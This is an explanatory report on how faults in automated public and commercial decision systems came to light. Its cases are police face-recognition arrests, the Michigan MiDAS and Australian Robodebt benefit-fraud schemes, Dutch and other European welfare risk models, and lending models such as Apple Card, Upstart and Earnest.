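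The Post could count cases in Miami because police there had kept detailed records since 2020. Over four years, they ran 2,500 searches and made at least 186 arrests in those cases, and more than 50 people were convicted. Only about 1 in 16 of the people arrested had learned that police used face recognition. The true share may be somewhat higher, because reporters could not contact everyone. Police also said some searches had other purposes, such as finding a known suspect's social-media account.

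Nobody outside the police had used the records to look for mistakes until the Post asked for them. The county's chief public defender learned which of his clients the software had helped to identify only when the Post gave him a list. The chief prosecutor said police had not told her office when they had used it in the vast majority of cases. The police and the prosecutors announced new disclosure rules after hearing the Post's findings, but the prosecutors would not commit to reviewing all 186 arrests.

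The search can also be missing from the case file because one organisation runs it and another makes the arrest. After a thief withdrew money from other people's accounts at bank branches in three Maryland counties, an investigator at the bank's headquarters emailed the thief's picture to a national list of police and private investigators. Somebody on the list replied with the name of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother. According to Yu and Wessler, the investigator told the first county's police that software had identified her, but not who had run it or how. The investigator told police in the other two counties only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's case. The software's guess now looked like a human identification, and it led to warrants for her arrest.

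Dillon's and Lipps's cases also involved more than one agency. The Pinellas County sheriff ran the system used in Dillon's case, an employee of the Jacksonville sheriff searched it, and Jacksonville Beach police got the warrant. In Lipps's case, an investigator in West Fargo used the software and a Fargo detective requested the warrant. In Reid's case, a Louisiana detective swore that he had been advised to look at Reid by "a credible source", which was in fact face-recognition software.

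Even a defendant who knows about the face recognition search may not get the details. In June 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that Francisco Arteaga, who was charged with armed robbery, was entitled to information about the software that had helped identify him. The New York City police had run the search and declined to provide that information. Prosecutors reduced the charges, and Arteaga pleaded guilty after four years in jail awaiting trial. He still says he is innocent, but the plea ended the case before any court could test the match.

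### Fifteen of twenty-three departments

For its January 2025 investigation, the Washington Post looked at what officers did after they got a face recognition match. Reporters identified 75 departments that use the technology, and 40 of them shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests. Records from 17 of the 40 lacked enough detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Fifteen of the other 23 departments, located across 12 states, had arrested suspects without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime, and most of those arrests violated the departments' own policies.

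The figure of 65 per cent (15 of 23 departments) is not an estimate for American police in general, because it covers only departments that kept usable records and were willing to share them. Other departments could be better or worse. The figure also counts departments rather than arrests, so a department with one bad arrest counts the same as a department with fifty. And some people arrested on a match alone are guilty. The investigation is good evidence that many departments skipped the step that their own policies relied on to catch false matches, but it does not show how often they arrested the wrong person.

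One of the 15 was the police department in Florence, Kentucky, where officers had arrested people without independent corroboration in four cases. One suspect had pleaded guilty to theft, and the other three cases were pending. The local prosecutor told the Post that he trusted officers to use their judgement and common sense.

Almost two years later, in November 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith let a lawsuit over a Florence arrest continue. Alain Vizcay Osorio is suing Ryan Kilmer, a detective there, for false arrest and malicious prosecution over a cheque fraud. Meredith also refused for now to grant Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they have broken clearly established law. According to ID Tech, citing Reuters, the judge saw "good reason" to believe that Kilmer would not have got a warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio. Kilmer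 denies wrongdoing, and no court has decided whether he is liable.

The Post did not name the three people whose cases were pending when it reported on Florence. Osorio may have been one of them, since prosecutors dropped his charges in 2025. Whether or not he was, the Post's reporters had documented the department's practice long before a judge considered one man's claim about it. A model policy for police from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet already treated a search result as only a lead, not as enough to establish probable cause, the level of evidence the law requires for an arrest.

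### What laboratory tests could warn of

NIST, the federal standards institute, published evidence of the risk in December 2019, before any of these cases became widely known. Its study of demographic differences found that some software was up to 100 times as likely to misidentify Asian and Black people as White men. The next month, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, who is Black. They had already arrested Michael Oliver, and Woodbridge police had arrested Parks, but the public did not yet know about either case.

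NIST could not have found the wrongful arrests, because its researchers ran algorithms on large collections of photographs and counted the errors, but did not examine police case files. They could show that false matches would be more common for some groups, but not that anyone had been jailed because of one. The arrests that later became known were consistent with this warning. Seven of the eight wrongly arrested people known to the Post in January 2025 were Black. That doesn't prove that the software's bias caused the pattern, because police may also search for Black suspects more often, and booking-photograph databases may hold a disproportionate number of Black people.

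According to the Washington Post, the software performs almost perfectly in laboratory tests with clear photographs, though the rate of false matches varies with the algorithm and the threshold. A grainy still contains less of the detail that distinguishes one person from another, so a stranger may score higher than the true match. The software may still return candidates from a poor image, as it did for the half-covered face in Gatlin's case, and tests on clear photographs don't measure how often those candidates are wrong.

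Katie Kinsey of the Policing Project at New York University's law school told the Post that no independent test had measured the software's accuracy as police typically use it, with poor images and an officer choosing from a list. Such a test would have to include the officer as well as the algorithm.

In July 2024 Miami police arrested Jason Vernau for cashing a fraudulent cheque for $36,000, after running an image from a bank's camera through face recognition. The man in the image was Vernau, but he had been cashing a legitimate cheque for $1,500, and the bank had sent police the wrong clip. He spent three days in jail. Even a perfect algorithm would not have prevented the arrest, and a laboratory test would count the search as a success. Checking the time of the transaction would have cleared him.

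Such checks also made some large investigations work. Federal investigators used face recognition after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, but they also gathered phone-location data and social-media posts, and the cases led to more than 1,200 convictions.

### Counting the known cases

The Post knew of seven wrongful arrests in October 2024 and eight in January 2025. Yu and Wessler listed fourteen in April 2026, and the ACLU counted fifteen that June. At least four people on the April list had already been arrested when the Post counted eight. Eleven of the fourteen arrests on that list had happened by the end of 2024, and the Post's eight included Vernau, whom the ACLU leaves out. The longest delay was for Kimberlee Williams, who was arrested nearly five years before the ACLU's account of her case.

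The ACLU does not name Kentucky among the states, so the June figure apparently also leaves out Osorio. Adding him brings the known American total to at least sixteen, or seventeen with Vernau, whose arrest depended on a face search even though the match was correct.

One of the newer cases nearly left no public trace. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, reported that Jacksonville sheriff's officers had wrongly arrested a man she calls "Nick". He may be the North Carolina man whose three months in jail the ACLU mentioned in June. If so, the count of fifteen may already include him. A judge had ordered officials to expunge, or erase, the records of Nick's case, but at least one police report survived. Expungement protects innocent people from an arrest record that could lose them a job, but it also removes the documents a reporter or auditor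 would need to discover that the arrest was a mistake.

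## How were faulty benefit-fraud systems exposed?

A benefits agency that accuses someone of fraud normally has to write to them, so the accused usually know more than people arrested after an undisclosed face search. A large agency also sends thousands of similar letters, so a legal clinic or a reporter may notice the pattern. Even so, Michigan let a computer issue false fraud findings for almost two years, and Australia pursued welfare recipients over unlawful debts for more than four years.

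### Michigan's overnight fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. The software searched for mismatches between what employers reported paying and what claimants reported. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC* calls it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". MiDAS followed decision trees that the agency had written.

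When the records disagreed, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer online or 14 on paper, and the agency's rules treated anyone who missed the deadline as having lied. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant also said the mistake was unintentional. The program had no way to distinguish a lie from a mistake. MiDAS usually issued its findings at night. It then billed the claimant for the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount, and if the claimant didn't pay, the state took their tax refunds and part of their wages.

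Patti Jo Cahoo stopped collecting benefits in June 2013. The following May, an examiner opened a fraud case against her and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account. She did not reply, and a year later the agency billed her for $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. Cahoo admitted deleting some of the agency's emails, but she had little reason to read them once she was no longer claiming benefits.

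Some claimants had sent the right information, but MiDAS could not read it. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprint of a 2017 Detroit Free Press investigation, describes records that the agency had lost or damaged while moving them from its old mainframe. Claimants' faxed forms went into a separate filing system that MiDAS could not search. The agency also spread a quarter's pay evenly over its weeks, so someone who lost a job halfway through the quarter appeared to have earned money while unemployed.

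### Who noticed in Michigan

Judges who heard claimants' appeals were among the first to recognise the fault. In April 2014, six months after MiDAS launched, one judge threw out a fraud finding against Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, and blamed a "glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system". In July, another judge wrote that MiDAS had been unable to read the information in the case. Each ruling helped one claimant, and the agency kept using the system. The Free Press obtained these rulings through a records request and reported on them three years later.

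Steve Gray, who ran a free legal clinic at the University of Michigan, had noticed a surge in clients accused of fraud. His colleague Luke Schaefer looked at public data and found 27,000 fraud cases in 2014, about five times the usual number. The two professors sent their findings to the US Department of Labor in May 2015, according to FOX 17's *Unemployment fraud investigation* (2015). FOX 17 had been running its own reports on innocent people accused of fraud, and a federal lawsuit was already pending. In *Criminalizing the unemployed* (2015), published that July, the Detroit weekly Metro Times followed a claimant to her hearing. Michigan Public (2015) reported on a man who had spent $2,000 on a lawyer to clear himself.

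The agency maintained that MiDAS worked well, but in August 2015 it stopped the computer from issuing fraud findings without human involvement. Its director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, later testified that staff had told her the system was finding fraud too often. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* also records that Stephen Geskey, a lawyer at the agency, had recommended against the decision trees used to find fraud. He said his advice "went unheeded", though it is unclear whether he gave it to Moffet-Massey, her predecessor or both.

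The Department of Labor warned the agency in September that a computer may not make the final decision on fraud, and in November it formally found a breach of federal rules. Moffet-Massey disputed the department's reading of the rules. The state's Auditor General published an audit in February 2016, six months after the shutdown. According to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), the audit found that judges had upheld only 8 per cent of the fraud findings that came before them and had reversed, dismissed, changed or sent back the rest. A second audit that April found that the agency had explained its accusations poorly (FOX 17, 2016).

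The auditors therefore confirmed a problem that claimants, lawyers and local reporters had already made public. But the 8 per cent figure covered every appeal that judges had decided, not just the ones that reached a reporter.

### Reopening old decisions

Appeals could not show how often MiDAS was wrong, because few of the accused appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) counts 4,955 fraud cases that went through appeals and 62,784 that did not, so about 7 per cent of the cases had come before a judge. People who appeal may also have stronger cases than others, or may have noticed the letter in time to appeal.

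The error rate became known only when the agency reopened past decisions. It began reviewing them in 2016 under pressure from federal officials, including the Michigan congressman Sander Levin, and re-examined 22,427 automated findings. Michigan Building Trades (2017) reports that 20,965 of them, or 93 per cent, were not fraud. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that Levin demanded that the state check the remaining cases too. The settlement of the federal lawsuit in early 2017 also required the agency to review its findings and suspend collection.

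| Fraud findings reviewed | Cases | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|
| First batch of automated findings, 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| All automated findings without an appeal, 2017 | 40,195 | 85% |
| Findings with some staff involvement, 2017 | 22,589 | 44% |

The famous 93 per cent figure therefore covers only the first batch. If that batch was part of the 40,195, the agency overturned about three quarters of the rest. SBAM, a small-business association in Michigan, put the total at 43,928 overturned findings, or about 70 per cent of those reviewed. Findings that involved staff had a lower error rate, though staff and the computer may have handled different kinds of case. Staff involvement was still a weak safeguard, since four in ten of those accusations were wrong.

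A claimant whose fraud finding was overturned could still owe money. The agency said that in most reversals, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to cheat. Kristen Mendyk, a plaintiff in Cahoo's lawsuit, accepted that she had misreported her wages but said it was a mistake. In other reversals, the overpayment itself was in doubt. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the averaging of quarterly wages accounted for 72 per cent of the reversals in the first 14,454 cases with staff involvement. The Department of Labor had since disallowed that practice, and the agency could restore a finding only if the employer supplied a week-by-week breakdown.

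The review was possible because the agency could still retrieve most of the old cases. MiDAS also marked the steps it had taken automatically with the word "batch". An agency witness said that an examiner had made the findings against Mendyk, but the judge noticed that every step was marked "batch" and that the steps had occurred seconds apart, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. The agency reopened only the cases of people it had accused, so the review did not measure how much fraud MiDAS missed. That would have required checking a random sample of other claimants.

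The agency said in 2017 that it was refunding $20.8 million. A separate class action, filed in 2015, reached Michigan's Supreme Court twice before the state agreed to pay another $20 million. The Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) records the final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the agency turned off the automatic findings. In Cahoo's own lawsuit, an appeal court ruled for the agency's supervisors because their procedures had not violated any clearly established law, according to the summary in Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

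### Averaging a year's pay in Australia

Australia made Michigan's averaging mistake on a national scale. Its Department of Human Services called the system Online Compliance Intervention, but it became widely known as Robodebt. Unemployment and student benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office had only the total each employer had paid over a longer period, often a year. The department divided that total by the number of fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported.

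Suppose a woman earns A$13,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second, when she claims benefits. She reports both halves correctly. The department divides the A$13,000 across the year's 26 fortnights and gets A$500 for each.

| Each fortnight | Working half | Idle half |
|---|---|---|
| Actual and reported earnings | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$500 | A$500 |
| Apparently undeclared | nothing | A$500 |

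Averaging makes it look as if she hid A$6,500 over the 13 fortnights she didn't work. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight (an invented rule, but typical of such schemes), the department concludes that it overpaid her by A$200 each fortnight, or A$2,600 in all, when she actually owes nothing. The fortnights she worked don't cancel the error, because she claimed no benefits then. Averaging is accurate only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, and they are less likely to need benefits for part of the year. The royal commission's expert noted on the site Austaxpolicy that students were especially exposed because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

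The department did ask people to correct the figures, but if they didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips from as long ago as 2010, it treated the averaged figure as true. It had previously used its legal powers to get the missing details from employers, but now left that work to the people it suspected. This made the checks far cheaper. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) reports that staff had been investigating about 20,000 mismatches a year by hand, and that the department expected to handle 783,000 in 2016–17.

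### The warnings before the court case

In 2014, before averaging began, government lawyers suggested that it might be inconsistent with social security law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a senior official at the Department of Human Services, intentionally misled officials in another department while they were preparing the proposal for a cabinet committee in 2015. The committee approved the proposal without learning about the averaging or the legal problem.

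The public learned of the problem in late 2016, a few months after the system became fully automated. People who had received debt letters complained to journalists and politicians, and volunteers set up a website, #NotMyDebt, to collect their stories. The department paused the system in January 2017 to make improvements, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, opened an investigation.

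An independent official body was now examining the right system at the right time, with access to the department's staff and documents. Richard Glenn, then the acting Ombudsman, reported in April. He criticised confusing letters, long telephone queues and poor planning, and he recognised that averaging could overstate a debt when someone's income varied. But he said he was satisfied that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS at the time". By that standard, the A$2,600 debt in the example above counts as accurate unless the woman finds her payslips.

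Critics were quoting the finding that about 20 per cent of the people contacted turned out to have no debt, which newspapers had called the error rate. Glenn replied that the share had been the same under the old manual checks. Both sides were using a figure that could not measure the error rate, because any debt that a person failed to disprove was counted as correct.

The anti-corruption commission found in March 2026 that Serena Wilson, a senior official in the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's office during its investigation. The royal commission had earlier found that she did not mention the 2014 legal advice at a meeting in January 2017. When her department later handed over the advice, it falsely said the advice concerned a different proposal. The anti-corruption commission classed her conduct as serious corruption but did not refer her to prosecutors,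 because key admissions would be inadmissible in a criminal trial. If Glenn had received an honest account of the advice, he might have looked harder at whether averaging was lawful. But he accepted the department's business rules, which suggests that he might still have left the question to others.

In March 2017, a month before Glenn reported, Terry Carney, a law professor and member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. He ruled the same way four more times that year. The Canberra Times explains that this changed little because the tribunal heard first-level benefit appeals in private and did not publish the decisions. If the department had appealed, the cases would have moved to a public level, but it paid up in the individual cases and kept averaging. The royal commission later counted 431 tribunal decisions that did not accept debts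 calculated by averaging, against 114 that did. Carney lost his post in September 2017 and published his argument in a law journal in 2018. His article helped to prompt the Department of Social Services to ask outside lawyers for advice. In August 2018 they wrote in a draft that averaging was not permissible, but Social Services never had the draft finalised.

A public court case finally forced the government to respond. Victoria Legal Aid sued on behalf of Madeleine Masterton in early 2019, and the department wiped her debt, which could have left the court with nothing to decide. The lawyers brought a second case for Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, told it that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. The government conceded Amato's case, and in November the Federal Court declared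 her debt unlawful. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, most people affected by Robodebt received their demands after early 2017, so the delay between the first public warnings and the court order caused much of the harm.

Australia never produced an error rate comparable to Michigan's 93 per cent. The government cancelled every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, as APRA (2024) recounts. Because the legal ruling was about the method, it settled hundreds of thousands of cases together. The government did not need to establish which people had been overpaid, so the accuracy of each debt remained unknown.

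The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations in its July 2023 report, including publishing important first-level tribunal decisions, legally requiring officials to assist the Ombudsman, and giving a body the power to audit automated decisions. A class action had ended in 2020 with A$112 million for the victims, but their lawyers returned to court with evidence the commission had uncovered. In June 2026 a judge approved a further settlement, including A$475 million for about 125,000 people, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). Parliament passed a law in September to protect the payments from tax and benefit deductions, and AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that they were due by the end of the year.

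### Three Dutch cases

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal began with a harsh rule about the share of childcare costs that parents had to pay themselves. If they could not prove they had paid all of it, the tax authority often demanded back the whole year's allowance, which could be tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 the authority also used a risk model to choose which applications staff should check, and one input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. But the model did not cause every false accusation. In the best-known case, a fraud team suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven and stopped the allowances of hundreds of parents who used it.

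Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran that agency, took up the parents' cases and found in the files that the authority had withheld evidence. The National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of the parents in August 2017, before the story became a national scandal. Inside the authority, legal adviser Sandra Palmen had written in March 2017 that it had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents. Her managers did not follow her advice, and her memo did not become public until 2020. Reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL pursued the story from 2018, while two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, pressed ministers for documents. The data protection regulator concluded in July 2020 that the authority's use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December, and the government resigned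 the next month.

The authorities invited parents to come forward, and nearly 70,000 did. Officials accepted more than half of them as victims. These numbers depend on who applied, because nobody sampled past decisions to find the error rate. They also combine the effects of the rule, the fraud team and the model.

Civil-rights groups and a trade union sued the Dutch state over SyRI, a system that combined government databases to flag possible benefit and tax fraud. They argued that the law behind it violated the right to private life, so they did not need a wrongly accused person to make their case. In February 2020 a court in The Hague agreed, partly because the government would not disclose the risk model or the indicators it used. The state did not appeal. Researchers who list abandoned systems, as Redden and colleagues did with 61, can attribute SyRI's end to legal action. But the lawsuit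 did not reveal whether SyRI's flags were right, because the government's secrecy had kept everyone from checking them.

Both reporting and auditing helped expose the fraud checks at DUO, the agency that pays Dutch student grants. Students who live away from their parents receive more money, and from 2012 DUO used a simple score to decide whose address to check. Vocational students, younger students and those registered close to their parents' home scored higher. In June 2023 journalists from Investico, NOS and the Higher Education Press Agency asked lawyers about students who had contested a fraud finding, and almost all of those students had a migration background.

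The journalists' findings were alarming but could not measure bias, because people who hire a lawyer are not a random sample of the people checked. The education minister stopped the use of the score and commissioned an investigation from PwC, an accounting firm. Algorithm Audit, a non-profit, then examined the selections with help from the national statistics office, which had grouped data on students' backgrounds that DUO lacked. The audits confirmed that the process had indirectly discriminated against students with a migration background. Journalists had exposed the problem, but confirming it for the whole population took auditors with access to data. The minister apologised in March 2024, and the government later set aside €61 million for more than 10,000 students.

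### Rotterdam and Amsterdam

In Rotterdam, an auditor raised concerns before journalists did. The city used a machine-learning model to rank welfare recipients for investigation, and in April 2021 its Court of Audit, an independent body that inspects the city's administration, warned that the model could produce biased results. Rotterdam stopped using it later that year. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, and the magazine *WIRED* obtained the model and published their analysis in March 2023. They changed one characteristic at a time in invented profiles and recorded the effect on the score. Being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could each make an investigation more likely.

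Rotterdam had already shelved the model when the journalists published. The case is often cited as a press exposé because their work was much more detailed than the official warning and many more people read it. But the auditor pointed out the risk first and the press measured it later, the reverse of the order at DUO.

Amsterdam went further and tested Smart Check, its model for picking out welfare applications to investigate, before putting it into full use. Early tests found that it wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens, so the developers adjusted the training data. In a live pilot in 2023, the model was instead biased against Dutch nationals and women. It also did little better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation, and the city abandoned it that November. *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and *Trouw* reported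 on the tests in 2025. The tests probably prevented much more harm than Rotterdam's audit, but few people would have heard of them if the city had not given journalists access to its files.

### Sweden, France and Britain

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used machine learning to choose which parents to investigate when they claimed benefits for staying home with a sick child. In November 2024, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* reported that the model disproportionately flagged women, people with a foreign background and people on low incomes, including many who had done nothing wrong. Their analysis depended on data that a government inspectorate had gathered for its own review. The data included people the agency had checked at random, so the journalists could compare them with those the model had chosen. The inspectorate had reported in 2018 that the model did not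 treat people equally, but the agency rejected the criticism, and the finding attracted little notice for six years.

In France, the national family-benefits fund scores recipients on their estimated risk of being overpaid. La Quadrature du Net, a digital-rights group, obtained the source code of older versions and published its analysis in 2023. A low income, unemployment and certain disability benefits all raised the score. The code showed how the score worked, but counting the people wrongly investigated would require the results of the fund's checks. Fifteen organisations challenged the system before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, in October 2024.

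Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has produced some of those results. In 2024 the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained figures on housing-benefit claims that the department's system had marked as high risk over three years. About two thirds of the marked claims that staff had reviewed were legitimate. The tool could still be useful, because a random selection would probably contain an even higher share of legitimate claims.

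The department also tested a machine-learning tool that looks for fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people. An internal analysis dated February 2024 found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" linked to age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department did not announce the finding, but it released the document to the Public Law Project, a legal charity, after a freedom-of-information request, and *The Guardian* reported on it that December. The department argued that staff always made the final decision. It withheld which age groups and nationalities fared worst, saying that fraudsters could exploit the information.

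## How have errors in credit models been found?

Lenders normally have to write to applicants they refuse, as benefits agencies do to people they accuse of fraud. People accused of fraud know whether they lied, but refused applicants often can't tell whether the lender made a mistake, because they can't compare their own decision with the thousands of others. The lender doesn't find out either, because without making the loan it can't learn whether the applicant would have repaid it (an example of selective labels).

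In 2021 Navy Federal Credit Union, which lends to members of the armed forces, veterans and their relatives, refused a mortgage to Bob Otondi, a Black business owner in Texas. It told him in a form letter that his income was too low for his debts. Otondi earned more than $100,000 a year and said he had no significant debts, and another lender approved him in about two weeks. He suspected racial discrimination, Tolan, Ash and Marsh reported for CNN in *The nation’s largest credit union rejected more than half its Black conventional mortgage applicants*. "I could never prove it," he said. Ted Spencer, a Black Navy veteran whom the same lender refused in 2019, never thought his race was a factor, and the approval figures that CNN showed him shocked him.

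Most of what the public has learned about faulty credit models concerns differences between groups, which nobody can detect without records of many applications.

### What counts as discrimination in lending

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US law from the 1970s, forbids lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Intentional discrimination is called *disparate treatment*. *Disparate impact* occurs when a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification.

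Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has moved house twice in a year, and this excludes Black applicants more often than White ones. Under the traditional test, the lender must show that the rule meets a legitimate business need. Even then, the rule is unlawful if another rule would meet that need about as well with less unequal results. A gap in approval rates is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove a violation. The federal government dropped this test from its rules under the Act in July 2026, after all the inquiries described here had begun.

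The Act also requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit.

### Apple Card

In August 2019 Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched a credit card, and Goldman decided who got one and on what terms. That November a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Goldman had offered him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple reported a similar gap between his limit and his wife's. Within days, Goldman reviewed both women's files again and raised their limits to match their husbands', which could easily have looked like an admission of fault.

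The New York State Department of Financial Services, the state's bank regulator, investigated Apple Card. According to its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), analysts examined Goldman's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, using a statistical technique called regression to compare men and women while allowing for differences in their finances. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and the Department found no unlawful discrimination.

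The Department also asked Goldman to explain its decision for each person who had complained to the regulator. Goldman could identify the reasons every time, such as missed payments or a lower credit score. Many of the couples assumed that sharing their finances entitled them to equal credit, but their individual credit histories differed, sometimes because only one spouse's name was on the mortgage.

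The regulator used Goldman's records to test a suspicion that no couple could have tested alone. Applicants had little other information, because the law requires lenders to explain refusals but not the size or price of the credit they grant. The regulator did criticise Goldman for poor customer service and for making customers wait six months to appeal, a policy the bank had dropped after the complaints.

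The Department did not publish its statistical results, so outsiders have to trust its conclusion. It also did not explain how it knew which applicants were women. Comparing people with the same credit history cannot reveal whether past discrimination gave women weaker histories. The Department acknowledged that credit scores can perpetuate inequality even when lenders obey the law.

### Upstart and its monitor

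The inquiry into Upstart, an online lender whose machine-learning model considers applicants' education as well as their finances, began with an advocacy group's test. In early 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center requested quotes for invented applicants who differed only in the university they had attended. A graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, was offered a loan that would cost about $3,500 more over five years than the one offered to a graduate of New York University.

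The test showed that an applicant's university could affect the price of a loan, but finding out whether Black borrowers in general fared worse required Upstart's records, not a few invented applicants. The Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil-rights law organisation, took their concerns to the company, and in December 2020 all three signed an agreement under which Upstart hired the civil-rights law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020). The firm would test whether the model disproportionately harmed any protected group and, if so, look for a less discriminatory model that predicted repayment about as well.

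The monitor, Relman Colfax, published four reports. The first, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2021), gave the legal background. In the second, that November, Relman Colfax reported that Upstart approved significantly fewer Black applicants than White ones. This comparison did not adjust for creditworthiness, so it did not establish a violation, but the monitor's method still required a search for alternatives.

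The monitor found no evidence that education or any other single variable acted as a close stand-in for race. It could not completely rule out that several variables did so together, as the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2021) noted. These findings gave little support to the advocates' original suspicion, but the inquiry it prompted found a gap that their test could not have measured.

By September 2022 the monitor had identified an alternative model that would probably have been viable. But Relman Colfax explains that Upstart had updated its own model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor could only recommend that the company repeat the search on the new version.

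Upstart's monitorship ended in disagreement in March 2024. The monitor had found no racial gap in prices, but one remained in approvals. The monitor proposed a less discriminatory model. According to the Student Borrower Protection Center (2024), Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations but rejected the model, arguing that it would make lending decisions too inaccurate.

Upstart and its monitor, Relman Colfax, disagreed partly about how much accuracy a lender should have to give up. Relman Colfax argued that comparisons between models should allow for uncertainty about how each will perform. For example, a lender's model might score 75 per cent on some measure of accuracy, but between 73 and 77 per cent when tested on different years' loans. An alternative that scores 74 per cent might do just as well next year. However, a lender with billions of dollars at stake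 may not want to risk even one percentage point. Upstart proposed its own alternative, but the monitor did not validate the claimed benefits, and no court has ruled on who was right.

### Earnest's internal records

Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company, in July 2025, after the state's attorney general investigated the company under consumer-protection law. Neither the settlement nor the attorney general's announcement of it, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), explains what prompted the investigation. The evidence came from inside the company and included its policies, details of its models and staff chat messages.

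One of Earnest's models used the rate at which former students of an applicant's college defaulted on their loans. The Massachusetts Attorney General's settlement with the company, an *Assurance of Discontinuance*, alleges that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones, but it doesn't give the size of the gap. Earnest stopped using the variable in that model in September 2017, nearly eight years before the settlement. The company denied all the allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

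The attorney general also alleged that Earnest gave applicants incorrect reasons for refusals. Employees had to choose reasons from a drop-down menu that sometimes left out educational factors the models used, and if the real reason was missing, they picked another. The company later used software to generate the reasons. When the software failed to produce one, an employee had to work out the reason without being able to see how the model had reached its result. The refusal letter, which is the main evidence most applicants have, could therefore have misled them.

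Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact, according to the attorney general. Its policy required written confirmation that any new lending criterion met its fair-lending standards, but its compliance officer never received any. The company must now test its models every year and record the inputs, prediction and decision for each application, and the repayment history of each loan.

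### What mortgage records can show

Mortgage lending is easier for outsiders to investigate. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 at first required banks and similar institutions to disclose only the totals of their home loans in each area. Congress expanded it in 1989, and most mortgage lenders now have to report each application to the government, including those they refuse. The public file leaves out names but includes each applicant's race, sex and income and whether the lender approved the loan, so a reporter can calculate a lender's refusal rate without its cooperation. The 2019 file covers more than 17 million applications from over 5,500 institutions.

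*How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data* (Martinez, 2021) explains how the non-profit newsroom The Markup used this file. Earlier newspaper investigations had found large racial gaps, but lenders replied that the data left out three things they considered: the applicant's debts relative to income, the loan's size relative to the property's value, and the applicant's credit score. The government began publishing the first two in 2019, and The Markup wanted to know whether accounting for them would eliminate the gap.

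Its reporters selected about 2.4 million applications for conventional home-purchase loans, which the government does not insure. They then used a regression to compare applicants of different races while holding income, debt, loan size and other factors constant.

| Applicants | Odds of refusal, compared with similar White applicants |
|---|---|
| Black | 1.8 times |
| Native American | 1.7 times |
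| Asian or Pacific Islander | 1.5 times |
| Latino | 1.4 times |

The Markup described Black applicants as 1.8 times as likely to be refused as White applicants, but its regression compared odds, not probabilities. If a lender refuses 10 per cent of White applicants, their odds of refusal are 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 1.8 gives 1 to 5, or a refusal rate of about 17 per cent for Black applicants. They would then be about 1.7 times as likely to be refused, which is still a large difference.

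Tolan and colleagues at CNN used the same source to examine individual lenders in 2022. They found that Navy Federal approved 77.1 per cent of White applicants for conventional home-purchase loans but only 48.5 per cent of Black applicants, the widest gap among the 50 largest lenders. It approved White applicants earning less than $62,000 about as often as Black applicants earning at least $140,000. The Markup had already named Navy Federal among the lenders with wide gaps in 2021, and the gap had grown since.

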